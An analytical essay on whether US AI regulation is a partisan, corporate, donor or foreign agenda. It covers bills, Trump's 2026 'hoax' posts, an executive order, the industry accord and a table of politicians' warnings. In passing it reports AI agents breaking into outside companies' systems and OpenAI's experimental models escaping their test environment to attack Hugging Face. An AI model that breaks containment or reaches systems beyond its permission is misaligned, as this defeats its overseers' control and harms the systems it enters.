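# Is AI Regulation a Partisan or Foreign Agenda? The Claim and the Evidence

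## What the claim says and what would count as a test

Opponents of artificial intelligence (AI) regulation in the United States often argue that concern about AI safety serves a political agenda rather than responding to a real danger. Some attribute this agenda to the Democratic Party or the state of California, others to the AI companies, a circle of wealthy donors, the European Union or China. President Donald Trump made the claim bluntly in September 2026, when he called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax".

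The claim is true only if an interested party is behind the concern and the danger is not real. Proving the first part with donation records, votes and polls does not prove the second.

### Frontier AI, catastrophic risk and oversight

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a handful of companies build. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, and they often base it on the amount of computing used to train a model. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill by the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill does not cover a start-up that builds an app on another company's model.

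Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties or very large damage from AI. It could come from misuse, such as using a model to design a biological weapon, or from loss of human control over the system. Human extinction is the extreme case and gets most of the headlines, but legislators use a much lower threshold. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, set it at a mass-casualty event or at least $500 million in damage, The Nation (2024) reported. A person can find extinction far-fetched and still expect a cyberattack that does that much damage.

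Frontier AI oversight means rules for the developers of frontier models, covering testing, audits, incident reports and powers to halt a release. The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports and independent audits. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The term "AI regulation" is also used for limits on data centers, deepfake bans and rules for children's chatbots. Someone who wants fewer data centers in their county may have no view on audits, so a poll or vote on one issue is poor evidence about the other.

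### How the United States makes AI rules

State legislatures have done most of the lawmaking on AI so far. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. A state can regulate companies that do business there even if they are based elsewhere, so one large state's laws can affect the whole industry.

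Preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same matter, varies in strength. A draft that Obernolte and Trahan put forward in June 2026 would have suspended state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By November Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that state laws more protective than the federal one would stay in force, which lawyers call floor preemption.

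Someone's position on preemption does not reliably show whether they support federal oversight of AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models. At a December 2026 debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia opposed broad preemption but wanted Washington to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

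An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it. It cannot repeal a state's law by itself, so Trump's order of December 2025 put pressure on the states in other ways. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force that would fight their AI laws in court, and it withheld part of the federal broadband money from any state whose AI laws the administration judged "onerous".

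A federal statute is harder to pass. Most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Certain budget bills can pass with a simple majority through a procedure called reconciliation. In 2025 Republicans included the moratorium, a proposal to bar states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, in one of these bills, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won the House and 56 Senate seats in the November 2026 midterm elections. They are four seats short of 60, and they also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. An AI law in 2027 or 2028 will therefore need Republican support.

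### Five versions of the claim

Trump accused Democrats of promoting fears about AI, according to Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax*. A year earlier, David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, had accused Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of regulatory capture, meaning shaping rules to protect a regulated company from its competitors. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that accusation and one by Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, who wrote that safety groups were trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California.

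The donor version is older, and it did not begin as a Republican argument. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) discussed a Politico investigation of a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers in Washington. Effective altruism is a movement that encourages people to choose donations and careers by their estimated benefit, and is a major source of money for AI safety work. The blog complained that the network would produce policies *favoring* Silicon Valley.

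Later critics combined the complaint about donors with one about California. From the New World's *the past and future of ai safety*, a polemic against SB 1047, notes that the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* also complains that the bill would bind any company "doing business" in the state and so apply nationwide in practice.

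The exact wording of the Beijing version matters because Trump's posts make two different claims. The Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* reports that he wrote that China was the only one "happy" about a conspiracy against AI, which is a claim about who benefits. The Hindustan Times' *'Will be bigger than internet'* quotes another post in which he went further, predicting that the critics would turn out to be working for people without America's interests in mind. In the Brussels version, American legislators are importing rules from the European Union.

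| Version | A proponent | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic cause | Donald Trump | Democrats warned first; Republican politicians and voters mostly reject oversight | Early Republican warnings; Republican authors of frontier AI bills; Republican majorities for oversight |
| Company stunt | David Sacks | The alarm starts with the companies and grows when they stand to gain; they back rules that burden smaller rivals | The same warnings from people with nothing to sell; companies lobbying against the rules; rules that spare small firms |
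| Donor campaign | Naked Capitalism | Support follows the grants; people outside the funded network show little concern | Similar views among scientists, legislators and voters whom no grant reaches |
| California project | Sriram Krishnan | Bills start in Sacramento, and other states copy them or live under them | Other states, above all Republican ones, drafting their own bills |
| Brussels or Beijing project | Donald Trump (for Beijing) | Foreign money, officials or legal texts turn up behind American bills | No such trail; support for oversight from the legislators hardest on China |

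These versions do not form a single case, and some of them conflict. Sacks's charge holds only if the rules would help Anthropic. Trump asked why the leaders of an industry would call for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). The same rule can hardly both help a company and bankrupt it. A critic who cites every version in support of the claim is therefore citing arguments that weaken each other.

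Each version also has a strong and a weak reading, which need different evidence. Fiefia's bill in Utah, HB 286, would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It used the same 10^26 threshold as the FRONTIER Act and kept its heaviest duties for developers earning at least $500 million a year. It cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One such Republican bill disproves "only Democrats want this", but it does little to disprove "mostly Democrats want this", which has to be tested by counting sponsors, votes and laws across many states.

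### Four questions that people run together

Dates establish who raised the concern first, and polls and roll-call votes show who shares it now. Any evidence of who gains from it would be in money, market share and elections. Whether the danger is real depends on what the models can do, what has already gone wrong with them and what their successors are likely to do.

The answers differ more often than the debate suggests, because an issue can start in one camp, or in neither, and end up in another. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022 and followed AI bills through the legislatures of Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad support in both parties at first, which later narrowed. They propose four triggers for the partisan turn: how people define the problem, which policy tools they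 choose, who lobbies, and which older field of policy (policing, say, or consumer protection) absorbs the issue. Only about 2 percent of the legislators they contacted answered, and the bills of those years dealt with particular uses of AI, so the study is weak evidence about frontier models. Still, all four triggers can operate whether or not the danger is real, so two parties that disagree about AI in 2026 may be disagreeing about federal agencies rather than about the danger.

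Rejecting or accepting a statement because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. If one donor had paid for all the work on SB 1047, that would not change whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The same principle applies to investors who oppose regulation. They stand to profit from its absence, but their arguments may still be sound. In the 1940s, C. S. Lewis mocked a similar mistake, in which a debater assumes that his opponent is wrong and skips to explaining how he came to be wrong.

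Sometimes a claim about motive even assumes that the danger is real. The Los Angeles Times reported that in September 2026 Sacks told the AI companies to stop pretending their wish to slow down was purely altruistic, since they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. He may well be right, but the companies would have reason to worry about that liability only if their products might enable such an attack.

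### When motive does matter

Motive matters when the audience has to take a warning on trust. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, where he works on making AI systems do what their makers intend. In a post that RedState's *Trump* (2026) reproduces, he puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. An outsider cannot redo that estimate, so it is reasonable to ask what Hubinger would have said if the danger were small.

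In probability theory, the weight of a warning is the chance that the speaker would give it if the danger were real, divided by the chance that the speaker would give it if the danger were not. Suppose a listener starts out thinking that a danger has a 10 percent chance of being real, which is odds of 1 to 9. A disinterested expert would warn 80 percent of the time if the danger were real and 10 percent of the time if it were not. The ratio is 8, so the expert's warning raises the odds to 8 to 9, and the listener should now put the chance at about 47 percent. If the speaker is instead a company that profits from alarm and would warn 90 percent of the time either way, the ratio is 1 and the listener should stay at 10 percent.

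So a strong enough motive can leave a warning with no value as evidence, but it can't make the danger less likely than the listener thought before hearing the warning. Calling the warning a hoax requires much more than showing that the listener learned nothing from it.

The ratio depends on how much a warning hurts the speaker. Trump offered his question about oblivion and bankruptcy as grounds for suspicion, but people usually find a statement more credible when it hurts the person making it. Whether the companies' warnings deserve suspicion or more credence depends on whether the proposed rules would hurt them, which readers can check bill by bill.

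A speaker's motive hardly matters when outsiders can check the facts. In 2026 OpenAI said that its experimental models had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for storing code. Investigators can establish whether that happened without knowing why OpenAI talks about it.

### The party gap and the both-party majority

Two measures help show who shares the concern now. The party gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give the same answer or cast the same vote. A both-party majority exists when more than half of the Democrats and more than half of the Republicans give that answer. Reports on polls often mention only one of these measures, though the two can support opposite conclusions. The figures below are invented.

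| Invented proposal | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | Party gap | Majority in both parties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 58% | 30 points | Yes |
| B | 53% | 47% | 6 points | No |
| C | 75% | 35% | 40 points | No |

A newspaper could accurately headline the results for proposal A as either "Parties split by 30 points" or "Majorities in both parties agree". Proposal B has the smallest gap of the three but lacks a Republican majority. As a forecast about voters, the Democratic version of the claim predicts results like C. Results like A count against it, though they are consistent with the weaker claim that Democrats care more.

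The same calculation applies to votes in Congress. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, so the gap between the parties was about two points, whichever party the lone dissenter belonged to.

Polls need more care because the gap between the parties is a difference between two estimates, each with its own error. In a random sample of 400 Democrats and 400 Republicans, each party's figure has a margin of error of about 5 points either way when support is near 50 percent, and the gap has a margin of about 7. Proposal B's gap could then be pure chance. If 45 percent favor a proposal, 30 percent oppose it and the rest are undecided, supporters lead but are not a majority. The date of a poll can matter as much as its wording, since many voters form an opinion on a new subject from an elite cue, a signal from their own party's leaders. If Republican support for oversight fell after September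 2026, the drop might reflect Trump's influence over his voters and be poor evidence of what they thought of AI before he spoke.

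## The September 2026 "hoax" posts and what followed

Trump was responding to a week of warnings about AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, said that AI could "kill humanity by the end of the decade", the Hindustan Times reported. On Saturday 12 September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development after several incidents in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems. Trump was in Ireland that weekend for a golf tournament on his own course. On Sunday, he called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force, according to *'I am the Hoax Buster'* (Stan, 2026).

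### The posts in order

Press accounts disagree about the order of Trump's posts on Truth Social, his social network. NDTV Profit puts "I am the Hoax Buster" first, a post blaming Democrats about 20 minutes later, and a post about regulation third. Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026) starts the series with a post about climate change and ends it with the one about Democrats, less than 20 minutes later. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* puts the regulation post before the "Hoax Buster" one.

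Most of this can be worked out from the posts' identification numbers, because Truth Social runs on a modified version of Mastodon, an open-source program that builds the time of posting into each number. The number in Stan's link to the regulation post corresponds to 1:33 p.m. Eastern time on Monday 14 September. The number of the post that Raw Story embedded, apparently the climate one, corresponds to 4:53 p.m., half an hour before the site published its story. So the regulation post, which NDTV Profit listed last, came more than three hours before the other two.

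The post about guardrails is harder to date. Truthout dated it to Sunday, while the Los Angeles Times and *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) dated it to Monday. Monday starts five hours earlier in Ireland than in Washington, so both dates could be right.

| When (Eastern time) | What Trump wrote |
|---|---|
| 13 or 14 September, hour unknown | The only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" |
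| 14 September, hour unknown | There is a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, and only China is happy about it |
| 14 September, about 1:33 p.m. | No industry's leaders have ever asked for rules that would ruin them; AI destroying humanity is a hoax like the Russia investigation and his two impeachments |
| 14 September, about 4:53 p.m. | The people who warn about AI are the ones who warned about climate change, and they are "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause" |
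| Minutes later | "I am the Hoax Buster"; the AI scare is "even wilder" than the Russia hoax or the "Global Warming Scam" |
| By about 5:13 p.m. | The hoaxes all come from "Radical Left Dumocrats, who never give up, but seldom win" |

In the climate post, Trump also wrote that the critics were working for people who "do not have the best interests of the United States in mind". He named nobody and offered no evidence. The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles. Trump told the audience over the loudspeaker that "the robots will not be taking over", Basu reported.

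### The posts as an argument

Trump did not set out his case in steps, but the posts contain enough to reconstruct one:

1. The people who warn about AI are the same people who warned about climate change.
2. Their climate warnings turned out to be false.
3. Nobody should believe people who were wrong about one catastrophe when they warn of the next.
4. They are Democrats with a history of inventing scandals, or they work for someone hostile to the United States.
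5. Whoever wins the AI race wins everything, and a slowdown would give away the American lead over China.
6. A strong president and existing law already provide whatever control AI needs.

He concludes from these premises that the danger is invented and that AI needs no new regulation. The premises about China and existing law support only the second conclusion. Someone could think AI is very dangerous and still believe that Chinese models would be worse, or that prosecutors already have the powers they need.

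The premise about existing law conflicts with the word "hoax", because by claiming credit for restraining AI companies, Trump conceded that they could do something worth restraining. He boasted that his administration had stopped "AI 'people'" from doing bad or potentially bad things, and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as one of those people. He added that the government had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, the Los Angeles Times reported.

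The comparison with the Russia investigation and the impeachments adds little. Truthout objects that none of those was a hoax. But even if all of them had been baseless, they were accusations about Trump's own conduct, and his accusers' honesty has no bearing on what an AI model can do. Climate change is a better comparison because there too, experts are forecasting global harm.

### Do AI warnings repeat failed climate predictions?

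The climate comparison is valid only if the same people made both sets of warnings, the climate warnings were wrong, and that error is evidence about AI.

Few of the people who raised the alarm in September had any part in climate science. Coxon, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman come from AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton, who was due to brief members of Congress that month (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*), is a computer scientist. Trump's post also lumped them with people who oppose data centers in their neighborhoods, although Amodei and Altman need data centers for their businesses. The two causes do overlap among politicians. Barack Obama, who has long warned about global warming, had just urged Democrats to put AI at the center of their agenda.

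Whether the climate warnings failed depends on whether one looks at scientists' projections or at public slogans. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), by Zeke Hausfather and three other researchers, compared 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007 with later measurements. Ten matched. A model can have the physics right and still miss because its makers guessed wrongly about future emissions, so the team also compared how much warming each model produced for a given amount of extra heating. On that test, 14 of the 17 matched.

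The slogans did worse, and here Trump has a point. In 2009 Al Gore spoke of a 75 percent chance that the Arctic Ocean would be free of ice for part of the summer within five to seven years, which did not happen. Truthout's *Trump Compares AI Warnings to Past Climate Fears* reproduces a later post in which Trump mocked people who had said "We'll all be dead in twelve years because of Global Warming". The twelve years probably go back to a 2018 report by the United Nations climate panel, which found that the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 percent by 2030 to hold warming to 1.5 degrees Celsius. Some politicians and campaigners turned that deadline for cutting emissions into a date for the end of the world.

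Trump also claimed that "nobody was dead" from climate change. In response, Truthout cites the Lancet Countdown, an annual review of climate and health, which estimated that heat killed an average of 546,000 people a year over a decade. That figure overstates the deaths due to climate change because it includes people whom heat would have killed anyway. But the same review found that 84 percent of recent heat wave days would not have occurred without climate change, so some of the deaths must be due to it and Trump's claim is false.

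Even if the climate models had all been wrong, that would not show whether an AI agent can escape from a test environment. Supporters of AI regulation can't cite climate science's good record as evidence for their case either. Hausfather's team could check decades of climate forecasts against measured temperatures, but nobody has a comparable series of forecasts of AI catastrophe to check.

A similar but more modest argument is that people have wrongly predicted the end of the world many times, so a new prediction should start with low odds. That seems fair, though the record is a little biased, since no one would survive to record a correct prediction of extinction. The argument also applies only to extinction and gives no reason to doubt warnings of lesser catastrophes.

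### How allies took it up, and how some softened it

Conservative commentators repeated the climate comparison the same day. The National Memo's *Right-Wing Media Mock AI Concerns By Citing Climate 'Alarmism' And COVID 'Hysteria'*, a reprint from the liberal watchdog Media Matters, collects examples. Sean Hannity of Fox accused Obama of urging Democrats to "fearmonger AI" as they had done with global warming. The podcaster Ben Shapiro compared concerns about AI to "climate change apocalyptic talk", and Fox's Laura Ingraham compared them to the first months of "COVID hysteria". Jesse Watters, also of Fox, expected that "some people get rich and we all still survive".

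Will Cain, also of Fox, made a better argument. He said that vested interests had used fear to set nuclear power back half a century. His argument assumes only that too much caution does harm of its own, not that anyone is lying about AI. Hannity reassured his listeners that the United States already had guardrails to regulate and prosecute AI companies, even though he compared the danger to "bunk".

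House Speaker Mike Johnson tried to explain the word "hoax" to reporters on Tuesday 15 September. He said Trump meant a familiar cycle in which the media and social media get "spun up" and everyone hears that they will soon die. According to Truthout, he said Trump's point was that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". This is a much smaller claim than Trump's, because it alleges exaggeration but not deliberate deception. It also rejects a prediction that the more careful warnings do not contain. Even if the chance of human extinction within ten years were 10 percent, Johnson's prediction would have a 90 percent chance of being right.

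Two days earlier, Johnson had spoken of balancing national security against "making sure the models are safe", the Los Angeles Times reported. By contrast, the Defense Department posted a graphic, apparently made with AI, that promised "Americanism, not effective altruism", a slogan for the donor version of the claim. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had already suggested that the backlash was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season and to competition from open-source AI, according to Basu.

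Not everyone on the right joined in. At a debate in Dallas during the Republican midterm convention, Joe Allen, who used to cover AI for Steve Bannon's *War Room* podcast, called data centers incubators for "algorithmic immigrants" that had "already broken out and invaded other companies". His opponent, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, reportedly attributed complaints about AI to "psyops from China". Allen's joke applies a hard-line immigration argument to AI, so it seems unlikely to have come from a Democratic strategist.

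### The June executive order and the unpublished framework

Three months before the posts, Trump had signed an order that treats the most capable models as a security problem. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model apparently able to find weaknesses in the world's software, and gave access only to selected partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell then called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about it, according to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*.

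The White House planned a signing ceremony for 21 May and abruptly canceled it. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the cancellation to an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks, who reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. He signed a nearly identical text in private on 2 June. Among the changes, his staff cut the government's review window from 90 days to 30, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models*.

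The text of Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is public. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "other trusted partners", the first outside companies to get it. This window comes earlier than the review before public release that some press reports described. The order also tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

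Developers can decline to take part, and the order expressly rules out any mandatory license or preclearance. The tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order.

*Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes a sharp change of policy. The White House played the change down, writing on social media, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", since that would chill free speech and innovation. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction, but he worried that the agency's wide discretion would let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. Trump's threat about criminal and regulatory power, made alongside a mention of Amodei, makes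 that worry look reasonable.

The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework for reviewing models. In August the White House shared its outlines with a handful of technology companies, LaCasse reports, but by 10 September it had not published the details, so outsiders could not judge the framework. More than two dozen advocates from the left and the right signed a letter asking for the details, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the document under freedom of information law. When Trump called the danger a hoax, his administration had a procedure for examining dangerous models and was keeping it from the public.

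### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 19 September Trump again called the campaign against AI a Democratic hoax. In the same post he promised an "AI Force" and an AI czar, according to Stan (2026), *Trump says the AI backlash is a Democratic hoax*. The czar position had been vacant since March.

Ten days later, Trump and six companies (Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, each company promised to set up an internal team to monitor what its models can do, work with outside auditors and appoint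 an independent committee to supervise the team. Trump called the deal morally binding and praised self-regulation. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was also considering whether to give it legal force.

These commitments cover less than the FRONTIER Act would. They include audits but don't let the government halt a release. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells AI audits, so she gains if the government sets standards for them. But the question is a good one, because a company that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one.

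On 4 October, Trump announced the promised Force. He had modeled the idea on the Space Force, a military service that Congress created by law, but the new body was a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its main job is to coordinate federal work so that the United States keeps its lead, but Clayton must also draw up "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", as quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind*. On 5 November, the Justice Department added its own task force to work with Clayton's against foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters who misuse the technology, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched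 something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

On 3 December members of the administration's task force met the six signatories and set the deadlines listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how their controls will work. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards in place, and each will aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance. None of these deadlines had arrived at the time of the meeting, so the Accord had not yet produced a published audit.

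### The administration's own account

Officials do not accept that the words and the actions conflict. The June order describes AI as a source of national strength that also brings "new national security considerations". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the order's aims as stronger cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and continued American leadership. On this view, the government should work with willing companies and prosecute criminals, while compulsory rules would only slow the country down. Attorney General Todd Blanche used the same terms in November, when he promised to keep the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad".

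On this reading, the hoax is the story about robots taking over, and the real threats are hackers and foreign governments. That position is coherent and fits the June order and the Justice Department's task force well, but it fits the December timetable badly. The controls that the companies must announce are meant to "monitor the alignment of models" and, in the White House's words, "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Such controls guard against models that do not do what their makers intend, whether or not a criminal is using them.

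A government might ask for such controls without believing in the danger. Trump gave up little by signing the Accord, and he signed it five weeks before the midterm elections, when it helped him to have an answer to public worry. The December meeting took place a month after the vote, so the election can't explain it. The new Democratic majorities might, because they gave both the White House and the companies a reason to get their own rules in place first. Officials could have had either motive without expecting human extinction. But if they had thought that uncontrolled models were purely a Democratic invention, they would have had little reason to make control of the models one of the first things they asked the companies to deliver.

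## Which politicians warned about AI, and when

Democrats were the first to warn about AI in presidential politics, but concern about it did not begin as a Democratic cause. Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton both spoke of dangers from AI before 2018, and scientists had been warning for decades by then. When the Senate took up the subject in 2023, Lindsey Graham, a Republican, pressed witnesses to accept a federal licensing agency.

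### The scientists and technologists came first

Two early warnings about AI came from people with no stake in American party politics. The British mathematician Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote in 1965 that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention humans needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

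Technology executives took up the idea in the 2010s. Sam Altman wrote in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In July 2017 Elon Musk gave a similar warning to a meeting of governors from both parties and asked them to regulate AI before it was too late. Both men had AI ventures, so their motives are open to question in a way that Turing's and Good's are not.

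In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published a letter asking AI companies to pause the development of more powerful models for six months. None of the major companies did, according to O'Brien (2025), *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*. Musk, the letter's best-known signatory, was quietly founding a competitor at the time. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a short statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In its *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, the center counts that statement among the forerunners of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence.

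### Twenty statements, 2016 to 2026

| Date | Speaker | Risk meant | Action asked for | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Barack Obama (D) | Hostile hackers using AI, for example against nuclear weapons | Better security, research money, light rules | Magazine interview |
| 2017 | Hillary Clinton (D) | Job losses; a threat to human existence | A national commission | Memoir and radio interview |
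| 16 May 2023 | Richard Blumenthal (D) | Job losses above all | Testing, disclosure, liability | Hearing transcript |
| 16 May 2023 | Josh Hawley (R) | Manipulation of voters and consumers | Company liability | Hearing transcript, press release |
| 16 May 2023 | Lindsey Graham (R) | Harm to users; drones that choose their own targets | An agency that grants and revokes licenses | Hearing transcript |
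| 25 July 2023 | Richard Blumenthal (D) | Loss of control, engineered viruses, extinction | Licenses, outside audits, a new agency | Hearing transcript |
| 25 July 2023 | Josh Hawley (R) | Harm to workers, children and consumers; corporate power | A right to sue AI companies | Hearing transcript |
| 2023 | Nancy Pelosi (D) | Not stated | Attention from Congress | A colleague's recollection |
| 2 February 2024 | Donald Trump (R) | Deepfakes | Unspecified, but "fast" | Television interview |
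| 16 April 2024 | Mitt Romney (R), with three other senators | Biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons | Federal oversight of frontier AI | Letter |
| 13 June 2024 | Donald Trump (R) | A deepfake that sets off a nuclear war | A lead over China | Podcast video |
| 11 February 2025 | JD Vance (R) | Censorship; too much regulation | Light rules | Speech |
| June 2025 | Marjorie Taylor Greene (R) | Abilities that nobody can foresee | Keep the states' power to regulate | Her post on X |
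| 22 October 2025 | Steve Bannon (R) and Susan Rice (D) | Superintelligence | A conditional ban | Signed statement |
| November 2025 | Ron DeSantis (R) | Censorship, harm to children, strain from data centers | Keep the states' power to regulate | His post on X |
| December 2025 | Spencer Cox (R) | Harm to children and families | "Pro-human" AI; room for states to act | Speech |
| 10 September 2026 | Barack Obama (D) | Not stated | A Democratic framework and a public debate | News report of a fundraiser |
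| 11 September 2026 | Hillary Clinton (D) | "Something really bad" | A commission; a plan that includes China | Television interview |
| November 2026 | Ted Cruz (R) | "Catastrophic risk" | Common ground between the parties | Remark to reporters |
| Early December 2026 | Bernie Sanders (I) | Loss of control | A permanent ban on superintelligence | Senate speech |

The table has eleven rows for Republicans and seven for Democrats, but these counts can't show which party worries more about AI. It lists prominent people who said something quotable, and a different choice of names would give different counts. Vance's row is hardly a warning about AI. John Thune, the Republican Senate leader, is missing because the Los Angeles Times described his work with Democrats on AI-assisted biological weapons and other catastrophic risks without quoting him.

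Even with a full list of quotations, it would be hard to judge what people meant. In 2026 Anusha Mathur of the Washington news site NOTUS sorted members of Congress by their public statements. She first put Representative Dave Min, a California Democrat, among AI's critics because he had said he feared "a revolution on our hands". When she emailed him to check, he replied with a statement that also praised AI's "tremendous innovation", so she moved him to the mixed group. She reclassified about a dozen Democrats in this way. Either the first quotations had misrepresented them or they disliked how the label looked, and we can't determine which from the quotations alone.

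### Obama, Cruz and Clinton before ChatGPT

While president, Obama discussed AI with *Wired* in 2016 and imagined an algorithm whose only task was to get the nuclear codes and launch missiles. But he said he had told his national security team not to worry much yet about machines taking over the world, and to worry instead about hostile people using AI to break into computer systems. He wanted government to fund research and regulate lightly at first. The next month Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired one of the first congressional hearings on AI, where an OpenAI co-founder was among the witnesses.

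Clinton went further than Obama. In her memoir *What Happened* (2017), she mentioned warnings from Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking that AI could threaten human existence, and wrote that she came home from each campaign trip to Silicon Valley more alarmed. In a radio interview that November, she said that as president she would have set up an expert commission to work out an American policy on AI.

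These remarks are the best evidence in the record that Democrats warned first, but poor evidence of a party strategy. Clinton wrote that her staff had lived in fear that she would start talking about "the rise of the robots" at a town hall in Iowa. Her advisers evidently thought the subject would lose votes, and she published her worries after the election.

### The Senate hearings of 2023

On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Altman, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and IBM's Christina Montgomery. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), records Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asking in his opening statement whether AI would turn out like the printing press or "more like the atom bomb". His questions were about elections and advertising, so it would be misleading to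 quote that line as a warning of mass death. He had read a paper showing that language models could predict how people would answer surveys, and he feared that campaigns or foreign governments would use such models to steer undecided voters. His office's *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023) also puts election integrity and company liability first.

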